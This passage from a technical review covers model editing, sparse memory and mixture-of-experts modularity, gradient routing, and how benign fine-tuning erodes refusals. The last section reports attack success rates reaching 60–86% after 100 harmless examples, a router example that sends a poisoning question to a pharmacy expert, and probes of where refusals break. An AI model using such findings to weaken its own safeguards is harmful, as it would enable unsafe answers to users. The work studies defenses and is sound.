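Causal tracing seems to show which component to replace. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers, then used ROME to edit each of those layers separately. If tracing identified the right place to edit, edits should have worked better at layers with larger tracing effects.

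Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

One weakness of this test is that ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, other editing methods, and related tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In all of these, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. Their experiments covered only short English statements and two fairly small models, so the results might differ for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

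Their tentative explanation is that each layer adds information to a running representation, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, even if only some do. Middle layers can be the best place to edit on average, as Meng and colleagues found, even if tracing doesn't help choose the layer for a particular fact.

A successful edit doesn't prove that the edited matrix held the fact, and the old fact may remain elsewhere in the network. This undermines the idea of a component that engineers can take out and replace. A milder version of the same problem appeared in the experiment with deliberately damaged image networks, where retraining the third block could repair a fault in the last layer.

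### Testing edits under realistic conditions

Many papers report that edits succeed almost every time. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets. The researchers edited each model only on questions it had got wrong and restored its original weights after each edit. Across six methods and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average reliability was 95.6% under the usual test conditions and 38.9% under realistic ones.

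Four features of the usual tests explain the gap. The question appears in exactly the form used for the edit, with no instructions before it. Teacher forcing feeds the model the correct earlier words of the answer even if it got them wrong. Each matching token earns partial credit. The output is cut off at the length of the correct answer, so anything the model would have added doesn't affect the score.

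Yang and colleagues changed these conditions in experiments that used 3,000 questions and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The table orders their results so that each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, and it gives reliability in percent.

| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| Instructions before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
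| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| No partial credit | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| No cut-off | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

FT-M is a form of fine-tuning. WISE and GRACE store the new facts in added memory modules.

Removing the cut-off caused the largest drop for every method except GRACE, which had already failed. Some of this drop came from models that had learned the correct answer but did not stop after giving it. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model correctly answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Other models followed a correct answer with false statements, which in a pharmacy assistant would be more serious than repetition.

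Teacher forcing causes a similar problem in research on memorized text. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used it to find 6,831 passages that a model seemed to have memorized. Only 634 passed a second test, in which the model had to generate the passage on its own. The second test also required a closer match, so teacher forcing doesn't account for the whole difference.

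### A thousand edits in a row

Facts keep changing, so a deployed model would need many edits. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another without restoring the weights in between, then tested the models under realistic conditions. The table averages their results over the three models, or over two for MEND, a method that uses a second network to predict the weight changes.

| Method | Reliability (%) | Locality (%) |
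|---|---|---|
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 1.8 | 100.0 |
| WISE | 10.9 | 9.7 |
| FT-M | 40.5 | 9.3 |

Yang and colleagues report an average reliability of 9.3% for all the methods except FT-M, but their table gives that figure only if FT-M is included. Without it, the average is about 2.8%. FT-M was the only method that retained a substantial share of the new facts, but it ruined most answers to unrelated questions. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer but almost never gave the new facts.

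Making several edits together didn't solve the problem. MEMIT worked best when it made all its edits in one batch, while FT-M worked best one edit at a time. In tests on the Llama 3 model, reliability after 1,000 edits stayed below 30% at every batch size tested. When Yang and colleagues gave MEMIT five batches of 20 facts, later batches damaged the earlier edits and were less successful.

### How the damage builds up

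In the small store, a second edit can partly undo the first. The weights again start at (1,1), and the old keys (1,0) and (0,1) are equally common. The first edit makes (1,1) give 3 and moves the weights to (1.5,1.5). The second edit requires (1,0) to give 2. ROME moves the weights to (2,1.5), so (1,1) now gives 3.5 instead of 3. If the engineers add the first edit's key to the old keys before making the second edit, the weights become (2,1.25) and (1,1) gives 3.25, which halves the error. Solving for both edits together gives the weights (2,1), which satisfy both exactly.

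In a large model, such errors accumulate along with the changes to the weights. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, measured the size of the edited matrix in GPT-2 XL as the sum of the absolute values of its weights. By the end of a series of edits, it had grown by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT. In a separate fine-tuning run, it changed by at most 0.27%. Limiting the size of each edit kept the model's internal representations closer to the original, but a small change in the weights doesn't guarantee good locality, since fine-tuning often causes forgetting without making the weights much larger.

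Liu and colleagues derived upper limits on the size of the weights after t edits.

| Method | How the limit grows |
|---|---|
| Ignoring earlier edits | In proportion to t |
| Protecting the keys of earlier edits | In proportion to log t |
| Matching the joint solution for all edits | Stays constant |

If the method ignores earlier edits, each new edit can be as large as the last. If it protects their keys, the matrix C grows roughly in proportion to t, the number of edits. Each update uses the inverse of C, so the limit on the size of the t-th edit shrinks like 1/t, and the sum of these limits grows like log t. In the joint solution, C and the sum of the required changes both grow in proportion to t, so the ratio of that sum to C stays bounded.

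Liu and colleagues turned the joint solution into a rule that needs only a running version of C, the original weights and the latest edit. They tested it by making 10,000 edits one at a time. In a Llama 3 model, earlier sequential versions of MEMIT and AlphaEdit had failed after about 2,000 edits. With the new rule, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters gave the new answer 91.3% of the time on CounterFact after all 10,000 edits. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, fell from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5% after all 10,000.

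But locality was already only 11.3% after 1,000 edits, and it fell to 8.8% by the end. A model can therefore have stable weights and good exam scores but still answer poorly about subjects close to the edited ones. The limits also depend on the keys and required changes staying bounded, which can stop being true as a model approaches collapse. When edits to one layer alter the keys in later layers, the new rule may no longer match the joint solution.

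### Preserving the other possible answers

The new rule controls the weights, while Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, try to control the output probabilities. The standard loss keeps pushing the new answer's probability towards 1, and nothing in it fixes how the remaining probability is shared among the other tokens. KLOD replaces it with

L = L(odds) + 0.6 × L(other tokens) + 1.2 × L(prompt)

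The first term raises the probability of each token in the new answer until it reaches 0.85, then has no further effect. The second is the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities of all other tokens, with each set of probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. The third penalizes changes in the model's predictions at the question's tokens.

Suppose a model gives the new president a probability of 0.1, the old president 0.6, a defeated candidate 0.2 and everyone else 0.1. An ideal KLOD update would raise the new president's probability to 0.85 and lower the other three to 0.10, 0.033 and 0.017. The old president would still be three times as likely as the defeated candidate.

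After 3,000 edits from CounterFact, a Llama 3 model trained with KLOD scored 44.8% for locality. The two most similar fine-tuning methods scored 1.9% and 1.8%. KLOD's generalization was lower, at 47.4% compared with 55.8% and 58.1%. On a Qwen model, KLOD scored higher than both methods on locality and generalization. Reliability was above 99% for all three methods on both models.

Jeong and colleagues call this sequential editing, but they trained on all 3,000 facts together, in shuffled batches over several passes, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when facts arrive one at a time. The main scores also use teacher forcing, which probably makes the edits look more successful than they would be in use. Even so, the edited model failed more than half of the locality test on CounterFact.

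### Supplying the fact in the prompt

Engineers can also leave the weights alone and use retrieval, which searches a maintained set of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. They then correct a fact by correcting a document. If the search adds nothing to the prompt, the model's output does not change. Deleting the document reverses the update. A sentence naming the new president can help with questions in either direction, because the model can read both names.

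There is some evidence that putting outside information in the prompt works. In the self-distillation experiments, a Qwen model did much better on tool-use problems when it was given example answers. That was an easy test of retrieval, because someone had already supplied the right example. Yang and colleagues didn't test methods of this kind, but they acknowledge that such methods may do better at answering questions.

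The main difficulty is recognizing when a stored fact applies. GRACE, for example, looks up its edits by the model's internal activity. With one edit and the exact original question, its reliability was 99.8%, but adding instructions before the question cut this to 41.2%. Text search may handle rewording better, but it can still miss the right document or return an outdated one. The model may also give the answer stored in its weights instead of the one in the prompt, and longer prompts take more computation.

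Retrieval is usually safer for facts such as the name of a president or the maximum dose of a drug, provided someone keeps the documents up to date. Editing has a clearer advantage when a model can't retrieve outside documents, or when the aim is to stop it from reproducing something. Adding a document can't remove a private passage the model has memorized. Hakimi and colleagues' method edits a few of the weights that produce such passages, but repeated attempts could still recover 24.5% of the 634 passages it was meant to suppress.

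## Building networks whose parts can be retrained alone

The methods described so far work on networks whose behaviours already share weights. An alternative is to build separate parts into a network before any shift occurs. An update, however large, can't affect the network's output for an old input if computing that output uses none of the weights the update changes. Designers try to achieve this by making each input use only a small part of the network.

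### A memory with a million slots

For sparse memory fine-tuning, Lin and colleagues replaced the MLP in layer 12 of a 22-layer language model with a memory of a million slots. Each slot has a key vector and a value vector. For every token, the model computes a query vector and finds the 32 slots whose keys have the largest inner products with it. A softmax turns these inner products into weights, and the lookup returns the weighted sum of the slots' values. Four such lookups run in parallel, so the model reads at most 128 slots per token.

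A batch of new text still reads thousands of slots, and some of them serve general purposes such as grammar. To find the slots specific to the new text, Lin and colleagues used TF-IDF, a score from document search that picks out the words most characteristic of a document:

score of slot i = (reads of slot i ÷ all reads in the batch) × log[(N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1)]

Here N is the number of background batches, and nᵢ is how many of them read slot i. The background was 1,000 batches of ordinary web text.

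Suppose slot A receives 1% of the reads in a new batch, and 900 of the background batches read it too. Slot B receives 0.4% of the reads, but only 9 background batches read it. A scores 0.0011 and B scores 0.0184, so B ranks higher. Training then changes the values of the top 500 slots and freezes everything else, including the keys.

In the trivia experiment, this method limited the drop on NaturalQuestions to 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning, while learning the new facts equally well. The difference depends partly on which of the memory model's weights are trained. Training every slot that a batch read gave similar learning but more forgetting, and training all the model's weights did far more damage. Ranking slots only by how often the new batch read them also increased forgetting.

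Part of the gap comes from the choice of optimizer. Lin and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent for the sparse method and AdamW for the other two, because each method worked best that way. With plain gradient descent, LoRA's best run scored 0.58 on the new facts and 0.09 on NaturalQuestions, compared with 0.14 on NaturalQuestions for runs that hardly changed the model. That is a loss of about a third, instead of 71% with AdamW, but the sparse method scored above 0.7 on the new facts. The sparse method also forgot less than the others when all three used AdamW.

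If the model reads none of the changed slots while processing a text, its output is exactly the same as before, since the keys and all the other layers are frozen. But teaching it a thousand facts, with 500 slots changed for each, could change up to half of the million slots, so after many updates the model may read at least one changed slot for many ordinary texts.

The experiments used a fairly small model and tested only factual learning. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval is the natural solution for this today, but they hope their method will extend to skills such as coding, where it is less clear what to retrieve.

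Lin and colleagues didn't test safety, and using web text as the background could be a problem for the pharmacy assistant. As with replay, web text contains few refusals, so a slot that helps the assistant refuse would look rarely used. If a batch of dosage questions also read that slot, it would rank high for overwriting. Adding harmful requests to the background batches should help. When Lin and colleagues changed the background from web text to the trivia questions themselves, the model forgot significantly more.

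### Adding a memory to an existing model

Few released models have a memory of this kind. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added one to a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. They replaced the MLPs in layers 8, 12 and 16 with new memories, which immediately made the model worse. They trained only the memories on general conversations to restore its abilities, then taught it new facts by training selected slots.

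The retrofitted model learned the facts within a few hundred steps. With full fine-tuning, it learned less in that time and forgot more. Goyal and colleagues compared TF-IDF with a score based on KL divergence, which gives more weight to slots that the model reads heavily on the new batch. TF-IDF preserved NaturalQuestions better when the new facts were trivia, while the KL score was more stable when the model learned from SimpleQA, another set of factual questions. They attribute this to the KL score keeping the model close to its background behaviour. However, the score only determines which slots are trained and doesn't restrict how far their values move.

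The retrofit changes the model much more than the updates it is meant to make safer. It removes three layers' worth of trained weights and trains their replacements only on the conversations used to repair the model. A company that retrofitted its pharmacy assistant would have to check that the assistant still refuses the requests it should before training it on pharmacy.

### Training experts separately

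Each layer of a mixture-of-experts network has several MLPs, called experts, instead of one. A small router scores the experts for every token, and the layer combines the outputs of the highest-scoring ones. Many recent language models use this design because it saves computation.

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, used it to keep subjects apart. They started with an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through its full training, and wanted to improve its mathematics, coding, tool use and safety. Their method, BAR, has three stages:

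1. For each subject, build a network with two experts per layer. One, the anchor, is a frozen copy of the original model's MLP, and the other learns the new subject. The mathematics and coding experts go through further pretraining on large collections of text, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. The tool-use and safety experts have only supervised fine-tuning.
2. Combine the anchor and the four trained experts in one network. If training has changed the shared layers, such as attention, average the different versions.
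3. Freeze everything except the router and train it on 5% of the supervised examples.

The table compares the result with three other ways of using the new data. The overall score also includes tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Overall | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Separate experts, merged (BAR) | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
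| Sequential training | 45.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 |
| Retraining on all subjects | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
| Retraining, with further pretraining | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |

BAR beat sequential training by 3.8 points overall, mostly because it scored higher in mathematics and code. The sequential model had no further pretraining on those subjects, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from keeping the experts separate.

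Morrison and colleagues argue that safety suffers in a single training pipeline because reinforcement learning on mathematics and code comes after the safety examples and partly undoes their effect. Their results are consistent with this, but the evidence is weak. Sequential training scored only 0.9 points lower on safety than BAR, and both methods raised the score by more than 40 points. The gap was 3.6 points for the model retrained with further pretraining.

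BAR's chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7, almost exactly as far as with sequential training, even though its anchor expert kept the original model's MLPs intact. Keeping those weights was not enough to preserve the original behaviour, because the merged model also depends on the new experts, the router and the averaged layers.

BAR also relies on replay. Every expert's supervised training included general examples like those used for the original model. The mathematics expert scored 15.7 on chat and 43.2 on safety when trained without these examples, compared with 40.9 and 72.7 with them.

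### Shared layers that had to change

Earlier methods pretrained experts separately with all the shared layers frozen. Morrison and colleagues found that this didn't work for later training. The tool-use expert had to learn new tokens that mark function calls. It scored 20.3 on tool use with the input embeddings and output layer frozen, and 46.4 with them unfrozen. A model with no tool-use training scored 19.6. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the reward stayed flat until the researchers unfroze the shared layers.

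Morrison and colleagues therefore unfroze the embeddings and output layer during supervised fine-tuning, and all the shared layers during reinforcement learning. As a result, each expert learned to work with its own version of attention but had to use the average after merging. Averaging did little harm here, lowering no expert's score in its own subject by more than 0.8 points. But when they trained complete models on the four subjects, including further pretraining, and averaged all their weights, the overall score fell to 6.5. The shared layers can apparently be averaged only if they haven't diverged too much.

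### The cost of upgrading one subject

To upgrade the model in one subject, engineers train a new expert, replace the old one with it and retrain the router. A coding expert trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning raised the merged model's code score by 16.5 points. Among the other scores, the largest change was a 1.9-point gain in chat, and safety fell by 0.3 points. Upgrading the mathematics expert raised the mathematics score by 13.0 points and the safety score by 1.1.

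BAR saves more compute as the number of subjects grows. If training one subject takes one unit of compute, adding four subjects one after another takes four units with BAR, plus the router training. Retraining on every subject each time takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units. The actual saving is somewhat smaller because BAR trains each expert alongside the anchor, which takes more compute than training an ordinary model of the same size. The finished network is also larger and slower to run. It works best with all five experts active for every token, and with only two active its mathematics score drops from 56.2 to 23.4.

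When all five experts are active, a new coding expert contributes to every answer, including refusals. Replacing it can also change the averaged shared layers that every other expert uses. In Morrison and colleagues' tests, an upgrade left other subjects nearly unaffected, but the design doesn't guarantee this.

The anchor is the one part that engineers currently can't replace without retraining every other expert, because those experts were all trained alongside it. If the company behind the pharmacy assistant wanted to move to a newer general model, it would have to retrain its pharmacy expert and any others it had added.

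### Splitting a model into task modules

BAR adds new parts to a model, whereas *ModularEvo* divides the model's existing weights into modules. Each module keeps the weights relevant to one task, and users run only the module they need. When a task changes, fine-tuning updates the relevant weights in its module. The method periodically merges these updates back into the full model.

In tests with three transformers and six tasks, this method outperformed the best competing methods by 2.34 percentage points over several rounds of updates, and the modules ran 2.22 times as fast. Merging lets the full model benefit from each update, which wouldn't happen if new knowledge stayed in a separate adapter. But it also means that an update can again damage other tasks through the weights they share.

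Running a module on its own also carries a risk for an assistant, because weights chosen for answering pharmacy questions, for example, could leave out some that the full model needs in order to refuse requests.

### Deciding where a network learns

Gradient routing creates separate parts during a single training run. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let engineers choose which data may update which region of a network. The forward pass, which computes the output, stays the same. As gradients travel back through the network, a mask multiplies them by numbers that depend on the training example. If a is the output of some neurons and m is the mask, the network passes on

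m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient. The result always equals a. With m = 1 the example trains the neurons as usual, and with m = 0 no gradient passes back through them.

In Cloud and colleagues' simplest experiment, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstructed the images from them. Gradients from the digits 0 to 4 could reach only the first 16 numbers, and gradients from 5 to 9 could reach only the last 16. To check the separation, they trained another network to reconstruct images from the last 16 numbers alone. It succeeded with 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

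Exact separation was harder in language models. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on general text. They then repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text and tested whether it could relearn virology from two examples. Afterwards the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology texts, compared with 0.03 on general text. The virology knowledge was partly concentrated in those neurons, but the rest of the network also depended on them.

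### How much depends on the labels

Gradient routing needs labels that assign examples to parts of the network, but not every example has to be labelled. Cloud and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of forests from a small model trained on children's stories. They added neurons, routed forest stories to them during training, and then deleted those neurons. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, routing removed more of the knowledge than retraining from scratch without the labelled stories, but when all of them were labelled, retraining made the knowledge harder to recover. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

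The proposed explanation for the success with partial labels is called absorption. Once the labelled examples have built useful features in one region of the network, unlabelled examples of the same kind use those features too. This reduces the error on the unlabelled examples, so training does less to build the same features in the rest of the network.

A third experiment trained an agent to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost on a small grid. The network had one expert for the diamond and one for the ghost, and a label sometimes revealed which of the two the agent had reached. With labels available for 5% of the squares, the diamond expert did about as well as other methods with six times as many labels. The task was very simple, and Cloud and colleagues warn that switching off one expert won't always leave coherent behaviour.

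All these experiments delete a region, switch it off or test what it contains, but none retrains a region after a distribution shift. To use gradient routing for that, engineers would have to guess before training which differences will matter later. A hospital could give each scanner its own region, but that wouldn't help if doctors later changed their definition of a tumour.

Later work tries to confine updates more strictly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out that masking neuron outputs still lets the routed data update some weights outside the chosen region, so its method sets the gradients of those weights to zero. It switches the region off on all other data, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) takes a similar approach in mixture-of-experts models. Hazardous text updates a set of removable experts, general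 text updates the original ones, and the shared layers stay frozen. Both kinds of text still update the routers.

### Effects that cross module boundaries

*Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) describes the most favourable case, in which a network sends two languages to different experts. If engineers train only one language's experts and freeze everything else, the update can affect the output for the other language only to the extent that its tokens also go to the trained experts.

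Subjects are harder to separate than languages. Routers choose experts for each token, and a question about poisoning may contain the name of a drug. If the router sends that token to a retrained pharmacy expert, the change in the token's representation reaches all the later layers, and attention can carry it to the tokens of the reply.

Updating the router can send questions to a different expert. Suppose its input is two features of each question, how much the question concerns doses and how much it concerns harm. The score for the pharmacy expert is the first feature, and the score for an expert that helps with refusals is the second. A question about poisoning has features (0.8, 1), so it goes to the refusal expert. The router then trains on a legitimate question with features (1, 0.9), and a step of size 0.3 changes the weights for the pharmacy expert from (1, 0) to (1.3, 0.27). The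 poisoning question now scores 0.8 × 1.3 + 1 × 0.27 = 1.31 for the pharmacy expert and still 1 for the refusal expert, so the router sends it to the pharmacy expert even though the refusal expert hasn't changed.

*MoB* (2025) calls this problem "gater forgetting". Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SAME*, found it in a model trained on eight tasks involving images and text. As the model learned later tasks, its routers increasingly sent inputs from the first task to different experts than before. To test whether routing explained all the forgetting, Xie and colleagues retrained the routers on the first task while keeping the later versions of the experts. Accuracy did not return to its original level, so the experts had also lost some of what they had learned.

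Their remedy uses the same kind of matrix as ROME to make experts change less in directions that old inputs use heavily. Router updates in directions that old inputs hardly use leave the routing of those inputs almost unchanged. However, the method only rescales router updates in the other directions and doesn't remove them, so some old inputs can still go to different experts.

A router's decisions can change even when its weights are frozen, because its input comes from earlier layers. An update to an expert in layer 5 can therefore change the choice of experts in layer 6. In the example above, if an earlier update raised the poisoning question's first feature from 0.8 to 1.1, the unchanged router would send the question to the pharmacy expert.

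Attention also comes before the router and can mix information that would have been useful to keep separate. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers*, note that attention has several heads, which pick up different features of the text, but a standard router sees only their combined output. Texts with different mixtures of features therefore end up at the same expert. For each expert, Chen and colleagues calculated an effective number of mixtures,

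N = 1 / Σ p²

where p is the share of the expert's old tokens that have a given mixture. Four equally common mixtures give N = 4. Experts with a higher N tended to forget more.

Chen and colleagues then gave each attention head its own router and experts. In a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters trained on eight tasks in sequence, this reduced the average drop in performance on earlier tasks from 11.2 to 4.5 percentage points. In a model with 8 billion parameters, it reduced the drop only from 5.5 to 5.1 points. They claim that attention is the primary cause of forgetting in these networks, but the result for the larger model gives that claim little support.

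### When the router does the work

A router can also make it look as if an expert has changed when it hasn't. *GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge. In mixture-of-experts models, standard unlearning methods often just sent the relevant questions to different experts and left the knowledge in the original ones. Forcing the original experts to run recovered 11% of it.

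The rerouting also affected questions whose answers the model was supposed to keep. Routing stability is the number of experts chosen both before and after the update, divided by the number chosen at either time. If a layer uses four experts and two remain the same, stability is 2/6, or 0.33. On these questions, it ranged from 0.21 to 0.45.

GRIP removes the part of each router update that would change an expert's score on retained inputs that already use that expert. For retained inputs that don't use the expert, its score may rise, but not enough for the router to select it. Applying these rules to all the retained data would take too much computation, so GRIP approximates them. Stability rose to at least 0.94. Forcing the original experts to run recovered only 3% of the knowledge.

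Refusals can depend on routing as well. In *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) trained three mixture-of-experts models on 5,500 ordinary instructions. As training went on, the routing of harmful requests drifted further from the original, and unsafe answers became more common. Both could be separate effects of training, so their correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

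Kim and colleagues tested how much routing matters to safety by adding a KL penalty on changes to how a model routed 100 harmful requests. They fine-tuned OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, on 5,000 summarization examples mixed with 500 harmful ones. It gave unsafe answers to 62% of test requests without the penalty and 5% with it. When the 5,000 examples were database queries instead, the figures were 64% and 17%. These results suggest that routing matters a great deal, though the penalty may also have restrained the layers that feed the routers. Because the training data contained harmful examples, the results don't show how much the penalty would help after benign fine-tuning.

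The hospital can avoid a learned router by keeping two first layers, one for each scanner, and using the one that matches the scan's source. If the later layers stay frozen, training the new first layer cannot affect results for scans from the old scanner. The pharmacy assistant has no equivalent label to identify who is asking, because a pharmacist and a poisoner can ask about a lethal dose in the same words.

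## How harmless retraining weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) that further training on ordinary, harmless data, known as benign fine-tuning, can make a model answer harmful requests it used to refuse. In later experiments, the effect has ranged from almost nothing to the loss of most refusals, and researchers disagree about the cause.

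### A hundred ordinary examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report some of the largest effects in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion. They tested each model as released and after extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They then trained all the weights on 100 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers, for five passes in batches of 20, which is only 25 gradient steps.

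The table shows the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers unsafely, as judged by another language model. The last column shows the change in score on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, after training on Alpaca.

| Model | Extra safety examples | Attack success before (%) | After 100 Alpaca examples (%) | After 100 Dolly examples (%) | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
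| Llama | None | 6.2 | 75.4 | 66.9 | −13.6 |
| Llama | 256 | 0 | 85.7 | 71.0 | −14.0 |
| Llama | About 10,000 | 0 | 59.6 | 64.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen | None | 7.3 | 63.6 | 73.6 | −4.6 |
| Qwen | 256 | 0 | 72.4 | 79.6 | −3.1 |
| Qwen | About 10,000 | 0 | 67.5 | 67.8 | −5.1 |

The extra safety training gave little lasting protection, and the method of safety training made little difference. A Llama model made safe through direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, went from 0% to 67%.

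Guo and colleagues stress that the models lost far less knowledge than safety. In a separate test, they taught both models to answer science questions, then trained them on the 100 Alpaca examples. They describe the resulting loss of accuracy as about 10%, and their figures show a fall from 90.9% to 77.4% for Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% for Qwen. Llama also lost about 14 points on MMLU, so its training was clearly harsh enough to damage more than refusals. The Qwen results are therefore better evidence that refusals are especially fragile.

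Accuracy and attack success aren't directly comparable, because whether a model refuses often depends on the first few words of its reply. Suppose the best opening for a refusal scores 3 higher than the best opening for a helpful answer. If these are the only two options, softmax gives the refusal a probability of 95%. If training lowers the difference by 5, that probability drops to 12%. All 100 examples may also push the difference the same way, since almost every answer in such a collection starts by helping, whatever its subject.

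### Recognizing harm without refusing

Guo and colleagues argue that the retrained models still recognize harmful requests but no longer refuse them. On their account, the middle layers represent the harm, the late layers turn that representation into a refusal, and benign fine-tuning disrupts only the late step. They call this step "routing", which is unrelated to the routers in mixture-of-experts models.

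To look for the surviving representation, they used a technique called the logit lens. It applies the model's final output matrix to the internal activity after each layer, which shows the words the model would favour if it stopped there. For each layer, they calculated

margin = highest score of any refusal token − highest score of any compliance token

Before benign fine-tuning, the scores of refusal tokens overtook those of compliance tokens in the late layers. After fine-tuning, refusal scores still rose through the middle and late layers, so some tendency to refuse had survived, but compliance scores rose earlier and higher and stayed ahead. The test can't show exactly what the model represents, because features that have little to do with harm might also raise the refusal scores.

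Next, they copied internal activity from the safe model into the retrained one, as causal tracing does between runs of a single model. They replaced the activity at the position where the reply begins, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the difference between the two models this restored:

effect = (margin after copying − retrained model's margin) / (safe model's margin − retrained model's margin)

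Copying the last layer's activity from the safe model into the retrained model restored 96.9% of the difference. Copying it from the retrained model into the safe model made the safe model favour compliance. Guo and colleagues conclude that the last layer's computation is the main cause of the change.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only a normalization step and the output matrix come after the last layer. If those were identical in both models, copying the safe model's last-layer activity into the retrained model would always restore 100% of the margin, even if an early layer had caused all of the damage. The effect of copying grew with depth, but that could also happen if small changes in many layers added up. A more informative test would be to put the safe model's last-layer weights into the retrained model and leave its earlier layers unchanged.

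The refusals were easy to restore. Training on 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after the 100 harmless examples, and 50 did the same after 5,000 harmless ones. Starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also helped and required no further training. In the Llama models, this lowered the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% after the smaller amount of extra safety training and from 59.6% to 2.1% after the larger amount.

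Ten examples are unlikely to have taught the model everything it needed to know about harm, so much of that knowledge had probably survived. Palit and colleagues similarly found that facts a network could no longer recall reappeared without further training on them. But 10 refusals could also teach a model to refuse too readily, and the knowledge tests used to check for side effects would not detect this. The opening phrase is even weaker evidence that the knowledge survived, because a reply that starts with an apology is likely to continue as a refusal whether or not the model recognizes harm.

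### Sharper last layers

The routing account also relies on measurements of Fisher information. For an update Δ of a given length, the KL estimate ½ΔᵀFΔ is greatest in the direction where F is largest, so Guo and colleagues define the sharpness of a weight matrix as

sharpness = the largest value of vᵀFv over all directions v of length 1

They measured safety with 100 harmful requests paired with refusals, and usefulness with 100 science questions paired with correct answers. In the released Llama model, safety depended on fewer directions than usefulness did. On average, the sharpest direction accounted for 49% of the curvature they measured for safety and 27% for usefulness. The gap was wider near the output. In the second-to-last layer, the shares were 72% and 22%.

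Extra safety training then reduced safety sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. After training on the 100 harmless examples, safety sharpness fell further in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's second MLP matrix, the kind of matrix that ROME edits. Sharpness for science rose 1.2-fold in the same matrix. When sharpness is 11.2 times as high, a step 30% as long causes the same divergence.

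These results do not easily explain the collapse. Low sharpness should make refusals harder to disturb, but the safety-trained models had low sharpness and still lost their refusals within 25 steps. Sharpness in the last layer rose only after the refusals had been lost.

How Guo and colleagues estimated F could explain part of the pattern. They always used refusals instead of answers sampled from the model's own predictions, a shortcut like the one van de Ven warned about. Suppose a model refuses with probability p and otherwise complies. For the difference between the refusal and compliance scores, the proper Fisher value is p(1 − p), while using only refusals gives (1 − p)².

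| Probability of refusing | Proper Fisher value | Value from refusals alone |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.81 |

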